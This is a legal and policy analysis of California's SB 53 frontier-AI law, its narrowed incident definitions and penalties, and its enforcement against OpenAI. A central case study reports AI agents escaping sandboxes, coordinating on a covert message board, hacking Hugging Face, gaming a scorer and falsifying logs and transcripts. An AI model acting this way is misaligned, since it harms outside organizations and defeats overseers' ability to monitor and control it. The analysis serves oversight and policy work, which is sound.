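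Diane Dixon, a Republican member of the Assembly, asked Wiener at the September hearing how anybody could know that the bill would not stifle innovation. The question had some weight because the Little Hoover Commission, a government watchdog, expected AI to add more than $400 billion to California's economy by 2030. Wiener answered that a serious accident would bring a harsh political reaction, so moderate rules now would protect the industry later. Dixon voted for the bill in committee that day.

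The remaining defense is that California should gather evidence before it regulates more heavily. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project called the transparency rules "evidence-generating policy", because nobody yet knows what the harms will be. This is close to the working group's view, and it justifies leaving out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

However, it does not justify all the cuts made in August and September, several of which reduced the evidence that the law would produce. The public lost the assessments of risk from internal use. The state lost reports of dangerous events in which nobody had yet been hurt, and it lost the notice sent when a model first crossed one of its developer's own danger thresholds, which would have been easy for the developer to provide. The cuts also removed the independent audits, which would have shown whether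 companies' accounts of themselves were true. The working group had written that transparency, though valuable, "is not sufficient" without outside checks. In July the privacy committee agreed and called independent audits essential to the bill's purpose. It still approved the bill in September, while noting that the audits were gone and calling the new enforcement terms "much more lenient" than SB 1047's.

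## Incident reporting and the OpenAI intrusion into Hugging Face

The September 2025 rewrite's cut to incident reporting had visible consequences within a year. Under the July text, a large developer would have had to tell the attorney general whenever somebody gained unauthorized access to a model's weights, altered them or copied them out of the company. The September 5 version kept that clause but applied it only if the event resulted in death or bodily injury.

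The rewrite also narrowed other kinds of incident. The table compares the final law with the July text as marked up by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| Kind of incident | July 2025 text | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Unauthorized access, alteration or removal | The same, but only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | The same words, with a narrower definition of catastrophic risk |
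| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury, or any damage to or loss of property | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception | The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | The same, but only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Danger thresholds | A model reaches one of the developer's own thresholds for the first time | Not reportable |

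These changes got little attention at the time. In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave them a single line among the changes meant to address opponents' concerns, noting that some categories now covered only events that "actually result in harm". At the September 11 hearing, Wiener went through the late amendments, including those on the revenue threshold, the fine and the confidential filings. According to the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), he did not mention the incident definitions, and no member asked about them.

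### The arguments over early warnings

Critics say the law now leaves out the events that would give the state time to act. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*, Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute called the theft of model weights "a huge, huge red flag" because the injuries come afterwards. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project noted that a stolen model probably still has some of its safeguards at first. Training them away takes time, which the authorities could use to try to trace the copy or warn likely targets. Under the final text, they may not hear about the theft until it is too late to do either. The developer would also have to find out that its stolen model had caused the injury, which the thief would have reason to hide.

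The committee's July and September analyses both describe the reporting system as a way to catch potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". That description fits the July text much better than the final text. The governor's working group had also pointed to other industries where governments collect reports of near misses as well as accidents.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena (2026) took this argument further in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary on the Hugging Face case. They argue that if companies must report only mass casualties or enormous losses, the government will learn little that it would not already know from the news. They would have companies report whatever is most likely to change the public's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected event, a sign of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a security failure.

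There is a reasonable case for a narrow duty to report. The July wording was so broad that, read literally, it would have required a report to the attorney general if an engineer opened an obsolete model's files without permission, or if a loss of control caused $50 of damage. The state must review every report developers file, and a large number of trivial ones could lead it to overlook the important ones.

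In September 2025, business groups also objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, and that a $1 million fine was too much for a paperwork error. They worried that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the confidential risk assessments sent to Cal OES. The same worry applies to incident reports, since an account of how someone broke into an AI company could help another intruder.

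Most of these objections concern the timing and detail of a report, and the law could address them without making reporting depend on an injury. Developers can already file a short statement and amend it later. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers could send a bare notice first and a full account after the emergency, and could report less urgent events in periodic batches with identifying details removed. The complaint about trivial events is stronger, but an injury requirement would exclude the most serious warnings along with the trivial events. The complaint instead supports a more careful definition, such as one limited to theft by outsiders or to losses above a set amount.

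### The intrusion of July 2026

The company Hugging Face runs a widely used public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, choosing each step and using software tools to carry it out.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had reduced their usual safeguards, which would have hidden what the models could do, and had placed the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. Without being instructed to, they got around both restrictions and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for help with the test.

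According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first signs had come two months earlier, on May 12, when an agent left a note for other agents in a shared internal service during a training run. Other agents later used the service as a message board. A team inside the company noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem on July 5 did not know about the message board or grasp how much the agents were communicating. Staff closed several gaps and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and had reached the internet again.

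Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to a Politico report quoted in *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California Assembly background paper for a legislative hearing. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one and obtained a limited amount of private data.

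Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help from OpenAI, and disclosed it on July 16. Meanwhile, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own networks and gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on July 19 prompted OpenAI to investigate. The next day, OpenAI connected its tests to the attack on Hugging Face, and it told the public on July 21.

OpenAI gave further details in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical account, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

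Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's premises for their analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the agents' behavior, mostly between July 7 and July 13.

Greenblatt (2026) reports, in a summary with the same title, that about 1,200 agents used the message board during that week and about 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI used only internally, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

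The attack grew out of an attempt to cheat on a test. Within hours the agents had found a shortcut to the answers, but they believed the automatic scorer would reject an answer if it detected cheating. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI says its version of the scorer never checked how an agent had reached an answer, so the intrusion did not improve the agents' scores.

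### Other incidents

This was the largest such case made public by that summer, but there were others. The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the intrusion, it disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model, which had left its sandbox and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also describes an April test in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message. The model did both, then went beyond the challenge and found a way to the wider internet.

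After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, after a configuration error left the test environment connected to the internet. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Meta's systems had also broken into outside organizations. It adds that Reuters later linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover these cases either.

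Anthropic searched for its three incidents and published them voluntarily, but a news organization uncovered the German one. OpenAI published its part in the Hugging Face attack soon after discovering it, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and the public did not learn until August about the warning signs from May. Nobody outside the companies can say how many similar events remain undisclosed.

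### The four kinds of incident, applied to the case

SB 53 covers frontier models both before and after release, and the state's incident report form includes a question about whether the event involved internal use. The case is therefore not exempt just because OpenAI was testing its models in-house. To count as a critical safety incident, the events must match one of the law's four definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces their exact wording.

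**Theft or alteration of model weights.** This kind does not apply because OpenAI's account describes stolen credentials and administrator access to a research cluster, but no theft or alteration of weights. The law also requires an injury, and none of the published accounts describes one.

**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents' conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk well, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but the harm was too small. The damage would have to exceed $1 billion. The law counts intangible property, so the cost of stolen data and compromised servers could go toward that total, but Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited.

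The statute covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, but it does not define loss of control. A definition would help in cases like this one. OpenAI did not know for days that its agents were attacking another company, which sounds like a loss of control. But OpenAI could still stop the test runs once it noticed, so a lawyer might call this a failure of supervision instead. The dispute makes no difference under the final law because nobody was hurt.

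Deception of the developer is the only kind of critical safety incident that does not require harm, and it is arguable whether the intrusion qualifies. The model must deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

When Arnold and Llerena considered the first of these conditions in July, nothing public showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Breaking out of a sandbox is not necessarily deceptive, and the agents might have been using every means they could find to complete the task.

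The METR and Redwood inquiry found that more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of those the investigators had, contained false results that agents had deliberately produced. An agent could appear to run one command while running another. Agents also altered some activity logs. They tried to rewrite the transcripts after the fact too, but the investigators did not see them succeed.

However, OpenAI could also cite the inquiry in its defense. Greenblatt writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer, and the false results the investigators saw were tests that a reader could easily spot. One of the worst exceptions was an agent that proposed a malicious software change with a misleading description.

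It therefore matters whether fooling the scorer amounts to deceiving OpenAI. The scorer only grades the test, so tricking it seems more like cheating in an exam than escaping supervision. That argument is less convincing for the transcripts, because OpenAI's staff and monitoring software rely on them to see what an agent has done. An agent that falsifies them undermines the monitoring even if it only aims to fool the scorer. But the statute refers to deception used "to subvert" controls or monitoring, so a court might want evidence that this was the aim.

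The condition about evaluations is easier to satisfy than some news reports suggest. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception aimed at the developer's controls, although KQED wrote that it expressly excludes the kind OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test was meant to make agents attack the software it had assigned to them, not to find out whether they would falsify their records, and Arnold and Llerena consider the condition arguably met. In the Mythos test in April, by contrast, the researcher had asked the model to escape. The exclusion also does not apply to the message board's beginnings in May, because those agents were in training and not under evaluation.

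The hardest condition to satisfy is the increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes its actions potentially more dangerous, and that this intrusion fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. The statute also sets no baseline for measuring the increase. A strict reader could argue that the deception itself must demonstrate the greater risk, and a few clumsy tests of false records do not obviously do that, however alarming the rest of the attack was.

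OpenAI itself, however, called the events a "warning shot" and evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which gives one investigator's personal view, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Hundreds of agents had pooled their work to attack a real company, and some had learned to falsify their own records. It is hard to think of a harmless event that would better show that a catastrophe involving autonomous hacking has become more likely.

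On balance, the evidence available by the end of August suggests the incident was reportable, though a company could defend the opposite view in good faith. But the 15-day reporting deadline had already passed by then. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, the deadline was August 4, three weeks before the inquiry published its evidence of deception. If it discovered the incident in late May, when a team first saw the messages and the internet access, the deadline passed in June, before the attack on Hugging Face began. The definition requires a developer to judge a model's deceptiveness and its effect on catastrophic risk when it may know very little about either. Arnold and Llerena mainly object that incident reports are supposed to produce this information, so a law should not require a company to have it already.

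### What the state concluded

Two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity on August 10. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in Cal OES's homeland security division, testified that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

Cal OES may be right, but it reached this view 16 days before METR, Redwood and OpenAI published their full accounts. The background paper for the hearing also gave legislators an incomplete description of the law. It listed incidents that developers must report as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but omitted deception, the only kind of incident that might have applied.

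A Cal OES spokesperson later defended the threshold to Mission Local, saying the law was never meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity problem. This is sensible as a general principle. If a criminal tricks an OpenAI employee into giving up a password, there is no obvious reason to treat it differently from the same trick at a bank. But in this case the AI models were the attackers, and the company that made them did not know it. A law about the dangers of frontier models could cover such attacks without covering ordinary data breaches.

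Assembly member Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. That is a fair defense of the law, since legislators were writing for dangers that had not yet arrived, but it also means they had no real cases to check the definitions against. Bauer-Kahan added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all. The attorney general has since announced an investigation into the hack.

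### Whether another text would have covered it

Wiener's view of SB 53 seems to have shifted over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still thought the law was strong and that he had worked hard with Governor Newsom to produce a meaningful bill the governor would sign. By September he was comparing it unfavorably with its predecessor. "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047," he told Mission Local, because that bill offered several ways to trigger its requirements.

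The text of SB 1047 supports this claim well. The bill would have required developers to report every "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning about it. These incidents included a model autonomously doing something its user had not requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The Hugging Face intrusion fits both descriptions, and neither requires deception or an injury.

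Under SB 1047, however, the incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, which is close to the hardest part of SB 53's fourth test. A company that denied any increase in catastrophic risk under SB 53 could have made much the same argument under SB 1047, but it could no longer have relied on the argument that the agents had not deceived anybody. Wiener's claim is therefore probably right, but the bill's wording does not make it certain.

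A 72-hour deadline would not have brought news of the July attack much sooner, since OpenAI made its role public within two days of the security alert. But if OpenAI had treated the forbidden internet access in late May as a failure of its controls, the attorney general could have known about the problem more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. That would have required the company to recognize what its staff had seen, and OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident had not understood it.

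Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel and a supporter of SB 1047, told Mission Local that the bill would have required companies to take further measures to prevent this kind of loss of control. The bill did require safeguards before training and the ability to shut a model down. It is unclear whether these requirements would have stopped the intrusion, since OpenAI already had controls that it believed would keep the agents isolated.

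Newsom's office replied that critics were ignoring SB 53, which it said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This answers the complaint about the veto better than the complaint about the threshold, because the law's yearly review covers the definitions of a frontier model and its developers but not the definition of a critical safety incident, which only the legislature can change.

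The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have covered the case more clearly than SB 1047. It required a report when loss of control of a model caused any damage to or loss of property, including intangible property, with no minimum amount and no need to show a greater risk of catastrophe. The agents took private data and compromised someone else's servers. OpenAI's only serious argument would have been that it had not really lost control. The falsified records might also have been enough by themselves to require a report under the clause on deception, which did not yet mention catastrophic risk.

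The July text would therefore very likely have required OpenAI to report the intrusion, but the legislature removed the relevant words seven weeks later. That text had the drawback of covering many smaller events too, though requiring a minimum loss of, say, $100,000 would have excluded most of them while still covering a sustained attack on another company.

New York's 2025 bill falls between the two California versions. It made incidents reportable if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and its list of incidents included a model acting without a user's request and a failure of human control. A spokesperson for the bill's Senate author said reportable incidents could include events that had not yet led to harm. As with SB 1047, the intrusion fits the list, and the dispute would have been about whether it showed an increased risk. New York later adopted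 California's definition, so the same four questions apply to its amended law.

Even if OpenAI had clearly been required to report the intrusion, the state would have learned little, because the California form requires only a short description and a few basic facts. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what the agents had been told to do, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether there had been earlier warnings, and when it planned to restart the tests. OpenAI and the outside investigators answered some of these questions in August, in far more detail than SB 53 requires, because OpenAI agreed to do so. Another company in the same position could send Cal OES a few sentences, or decide that its incident did not qualify and send nothing.

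## Penalties and legal liability

A court could fine a large frontier developer at most $1 million for failing to report an incident to Cal OES because it wrongly decided that the incident did not qualify. Section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code, the penalty clause of SB 53, sets this limit. The clause's wording in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026) matches the text Newsom signed.

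A large frontier developer owes a civil penalty if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish a required document or send it to the state, or produces one that does not comply with the law;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits;
- fails to report an incident as required;
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

The civil penalty under SB 53 depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it, so an injured person, a rival company or a local prosecutor cannot.

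The clause does not define severity or explain how to count violations, so courts will have to decide both. If a developer posts a report 30 days late, that is probably one violation, but a prosecutor might argue for 30. If executives repeat one false claim in five interviews, five violations seems a fair count. The California Legislature told courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which may favor the higher counts.

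The clause also authorizes only monetary penalties. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation, whereas SB 53 provides for such orders only in its whistleblower chapter. A few duties, such as keeping the unredacted version of a published document for five years, carry no penalty of their own.

### How the maximum fell from $10 million

The July 2025 text set fines on a scale based on whether the developer knew it was breaking the law and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The table compares the final law with that scale, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection drafted it.

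| Violation | July 2025 maximum | Final maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing and not dangerous | $10,000, or nothing if the developer corrected a first violation within 30 days of notice | $1 million |
| Knowing but not dangerous, or dangerous but unknowing | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, every later time | $10 million | $1 million |

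The final law cut the maximum fine tenfold only for the offense in the last row, though the whole change is usually described that way. The maximum for a first offense of the worst kind stayed the same, and the maximums for lesser violations rose. But the last row matters most for deterrence, because it applied to a company that had knowingly put lives at risk, paid a fine and done it again. Under the final law, such a company faces the same $1 million limit each time.

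Removing the scale gave business groups some grounds for their complaint about a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, since the July text would have capped the fine for an innocent late filing at $10,000 and given the company a chance to avoid it. The final law still ties the fine to severity, so a court that imposed the full $1 million for a harmless late report would be misapplying it. But without the scale, companies cannot be certain how small the fine for a minor mistake would be.

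At the September 11 hearing, according to the CalMatters transcript, Wiener told the committee that "we establish a penalty of $1 million per violation" but did not mention the earlier, higher maximum. The committee's written analysis did report the reduction.

### What the fine punishes

SB 53 does not set a fine for causing a disaster. The San Francisco Public Press misdescribed the law when it called the $1 million the maximum penalty for causing a mass-casualty event and divided it by 50 victims to get $20,000 per life.

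Suppose a terrorist uses a frontier model to make a chemical weapon and kills 60 people. The developer would owe no penalty under SB 53 if it had published its framework, followed it, told the truth about the model's risks and reported the incident on time. If it had skipped a safety test that its framework promised and concealed the result of another, it would owe up to $1 million for each violation, even if the attack had failed and killed nobody.

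The deaths could still affect the amount, because a court might reasonably treat a skipped test as more severe if the test would have prevented an attack. But they could not raise the penalty for that violation above $1 million. So the newspaper's underlying complaint, that the fines are tiny compared with the harm the law is meant to prevent, still holds after the correction. It also applies to the July text, which fined companies for dangerous violations of the bill's rules but set no fine for the harm itself.

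Building a model that might enable harm does not violate SB 53, though some opponents suggested otherwise. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, warned that companies might face liability for "what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done", according to the floor analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The concern is partly valid for the ban on false statements, since a court may have to decide whether a company's prediction about its model was misleading, but the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith gives a careful company considerable protection.

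### Three violations, under four sets of rules

The penalty clause applies only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, so a company with exactly $500 million would owe no penalty under it.

The company posts a transparency report late through an oversight, knowingly fails to report an incident, and knowingly releases a model without the biological-weapons risk test that its framework requires. The maximum total penalty for these three violations under SB 53 is $3 million, or 0.6% of the company's revenue.

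The July text would have set a lower maximum penalty in this case. If the unreported incident created no further danger but the missing test did, the limits for the three violations would have been $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million, for a total of $1.11 million. The July text set a higher maximum only for a company that repeatedly committed the most serious violations. If all three had been knowing and dangerous, the limits would have been $1 million, $10 million and $10 million, for a total of $21 million.

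New York's 2025 bill capped penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, so three violations could have cost $70 million. New York has since reduced these caps to $1 million and $3 million. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company, 3% is $15 million, so the limit is €15 million as long as a euro is worth more than a dollar.

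The table adds a second company with revenue of $100 billion. It assumes the worst case for each American text and a single European fine covering all three violations.

| Rules | Maximum for three violations | Share of $500 million | Share of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.003% |
| SB 53, July 2025 text | $21 million | 4.2% | 0.021% |
| New York's 2025 bill | $70 million | 14% | 0.07% |
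| EU AI Act | €15 million, or 3% of turnover if higher | Slightly over 3% | 3%, or $3 billion |

These figures are maximum penalties, and they apply to different duties. New York's bill, for example, did not require a transparency report for each model. Still, the comparison shows that whether a penalty is a fixed sum or a percentage matters more than whether it is $1 million or $10 million. Every American figure in the last column is negligible for the larger company, including the one that critics of SB 53 presented as better. Fixed sums burden the smallest company covered by the penalty clause most, even though the bill's sponsors wanted to spare smaller companies.

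### Developers below the revenue threshold

Since section 22757.15 covers only large frontier developers, the attorney general needs some other law to enforce the duties of smaller ones.

The most likely candidate is California's Unfair Competition Law, which makes businesses liable for civil penalties if they engage in unfair competition, according to a bill digest on CalMatters. The law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and courts have long let prosecutors use it against businesses that violate other statutes. The attorney general could argue that a start-up that hides a critical safety incident is engaging in an unlawful practice.

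SB 53's wording supports this argument. It reserves only the penalty "described in this section" to the attorney general, so it does not restrict other penalties, and it preserves remedies under existing law. A start-up would reply that the legislature deliberately penalized only large developers, and it could cite the finding that the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The attorney general seems to have the better case, because an exemption from one penalty does not permit a company to break the law, but the legislature could have addressed the point explicitly.

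Even if the argument succeeds, it fills only part of the gap. The ordinary penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is at most $2,500 per violation, so hiding one incident might cost a start-up $2,500, while a larger competitor would risk $1 million. An injunction is more useful, since a court could order the start-up to file the missing report. SB 53's own penalty clause lacks the power to stop violations, but the attorney general might partly make up for this by seeking the same kind of order against a large developer.

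### What victims can still claim

SB 53 adds to developers' duties under other law and does not limit any existing right or remedy. Someone harmed by a frontier model can still sue the developer for negligence by proving that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The developer may also face product liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. However, it is less settled how far an AI model counts as a product. Complying with SB 53 is not by itself a defense to either kind of claim.

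SB 53 gives victims no new claim for harm. They cannot sue a developer merely for violating its own framework, and they have no right to a share of any penalty. The act gives only employees a new right to sue, for violations of their whistleblower rights.

The law may still help victims indirectly, because a negligence case depends on evidence of what the company knew and what precautions were reasonable. A published framework shows what precautions the developer thought necessary. If the developer promised to run a test, skipped it, and released a model that then caused the kind of harm the test was meant to detect, a jury would need little expert testimony to recognize the failure. The law firm ZwillGen warns developers that misleading statements or disclosures may now lead to civil liability.

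A victim might go further and argue that violating SB 53 creates a presumption of negligence. California's Evidence Code allows that presumption when a company violates a statute, the violation causes an injury of the kind the statute was designed to prevent, and the victim belongs to the group it was meant to protect. The violation and the victim's membership in that group might be easy to prove. Causation would be harder, since a late report to Cal OES would rarely injure anyone, though a skipped safety test might. A victim's lawyer would surely also quote the legislature's finding that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, although that finding creates no duty.

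Some advocates for developers saw a risk that the bill would create evidence for lawsuits. *More on SB 53*, a critique of the bill, proposed exempting summaries of anonymous employee reports from discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. The final law did not adopt this proposal. It exempts several kinds of reports from public records requests, but that does not by itself protect them from discovery.

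If a court held that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable and that OpenAI had failed to report it, the state could collect at most $1 million for that failure, and Hugging Face would get none of it. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligent testing, but the outcome would be uncertain. OpenAI could not argue in defense that its agents caused the harm autonomously, because Assembly Bill 316, which Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53, bars developers from using that defense. But California courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, and most laws that let victims sue over hacking require the defendant to have gained access knowingly.

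Lawsuits are also less effective at deterring catastrophes that cause more damage than a developer can pay for. A developer worth $800 million cannot pay $5 billion in damages, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a $5 billion disaster than an $800 million one. This is a general weakness of lawsuits, and it is the main reason to want either rules that apply before harm occurs or compulsory insurance. SB 53 provides some such rules, but they are mostly commitments that developers choose for themselves.

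### Whether California traded liability away

The San Francisco Public Press wrote that late amendments to the California and New York bills removed "powerful liability, transparency and financial remedies" that their sponsors had proposed. For California, this account combines two losses that happened a year apart.

SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general seek damages for harm, including punitive damages. *New Laws for AI Developers* (Hess, 2025) notes that the state could also have sued a developer for failing to take "reasonable care" in a way that threatened public safety, even before anyone was hurt.

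No version of SB 53 imposed a general duty of reasonable care or provided damages for harm a model caused. For its first months, the bill had no safety rules for developers to violate. The July 8 version allowed a civil penalty but left the amount blank, and the committee then filled in the scale of fines. The September rewrite removed the $10 million fine for repeated grave violations. The final law's closest provision to a duty of care is its explicit requirement that a developer comply with its own framework.

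The critics are right that California gave up liability to get a law, if they mean the move from SB 1047 to SB 53. It is less clear that Newsom demanded this, because in his veto message he did not single out damages for criticism and he called for "severe consequences for bad actors". Wiener may still have expected a bill with damages to draw the same opposition as before, and the number of registered opponents did fall sharply for SB 53.

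Victims also lost less than the word "liability" suggests. The claims that Hess and the committee describe were the attorney general's to bring, so a victim who sued personally would still have relied mainly on ordinary negligence law. SB 1047 would have helped by stating what developers owed the public. Without it, victims must persuade a court to decide that case by case.

### Whether fines matter much

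Supporters of SB 53 can reply that the law was meant to work mainly through disclosure rather than fines. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe it as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". On this view, the fines only have to make companies disclose information that others can act on. Customers can choose a safer supplier, investors can ask about a broken promise, and legislators can see where a stricter rule is needed. The bad publicity from a lawsuit by the attorney general could also cost a company that sells to banks and governments far more than $1 million.

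A company's lawyers treat a legal duty differently from a promise in a blog post, even when the fine is small. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, who is critical of other parts of the law, told the San Francisco Public Press that even a low fine sends a message, because technology companies think in terms of transactions and would have no reason to comply without one. Adam Billen of Encode said at the September hearing that many companies had already promised basic testing and transparency, and that SB 53 would be the first law to hold them to those promises.

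Others doubt that this is enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) accepts that SB 53 makes developers accountable for their own commitments but calls "mere transparency" insufficient. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) also judges the law as a whole insufficient.

The reasoning of the governor's working group gives the doubters some support. The group predicted a "race to the top" in which companies improve their safety practices because outsiders can see who falls short. But it expected this from disclosure combined with third-party verification, and SB 53 requires only the disclosure. A violation won't hurt a company's reputation if nobody outside the company discovers it. Honest disclosure can even hurt a developer's reputation, since a developer that tests thoroughly and publishes alarming results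 may look worse than one that tests little and has nothing alarming to publish.

The Hugging Face case offers some evidence for both sides. OpenAI published its technical account after Cal OES had concluded that the law required no report, so the prospect of a fine for not reporting can hardly have been the reason. Concern for its reputation is a more plausible motive. But that concern did not lead OpenAI to disclose the warning signs in May, before the break-in was public.

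## Enforcement so far: the complaints against OpenAI and the state's investigation

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that California had sought a penalty from any company under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, but under older, more general laws. The closest thing to a test of SB 53 is a pair of accusations that OpenAI broke its own published rules, made by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that describes itself as an AI industry watchdog.

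SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with the frontier AI framework it publishes, which makes the framework's rules enforceable. "Once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it," Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune. Anyone can compare a company's framework with what the company discloses about a model, as the Midas Project did.

### The February complaint: GPT-5.3-Codex

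OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. A model at that level could, for instance, automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI was not certain the model could do this but could not rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

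The rating comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists the safeguards a model needs at each level. For High cybersecurity capability, it requires security controls and protection against misuse by customers. It also requires safeguards "meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving the people who oversee it.

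The Midas Project said OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The disputed promise concerns use of the model inside OpenAI, so the company could have broken it without releasing anything, although news coverage presented the alleged failure as a fault in the model's release.

The best evidence for the accusation comes from OpenAI. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but asynchronously, meaning it did not check actions before they took effect. OpenAI conceded in the system card that such monitoring did not prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report on internal use. In a Safeguards Report, the company explains why its precautions are sufficient.

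OpenAI replied that it had not needed those safeguards. In a note in the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require them only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model had not shown this ability in proxy tests, that internal experts had confirmed the result, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

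Nathan Calvin of Encode answered that OpenAI was blaming the wording instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor changed it before the release. "It doesn't look ambiguous to me," he wrote. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it first.

OpenAI's reading has more support in the text than Calvin allowed. The words "in conjunction with" come from the same row of the framework's table, in the column describing the danger. OpenAI wrote there that a model with both abilities could get around the company's controls and so undermine its handling of every other risk. If the safeguards exist to address that danger, it makes some sense to require them only when the danger is present. An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, interpreted the clause as the Midas Project does, but added the word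 "probably".

Two other parts of the framework support the critics. In a separate table, OpenAI already suggests a misalignment report for a model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category. On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity item would add little to that suggestion, except perhaps to make it a requirement. The framework also lists a lack of autonomy among the claims OpenAI may make in a Safeguards Report to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, so a lack of autonomy would be an odd reason for not needing the report.

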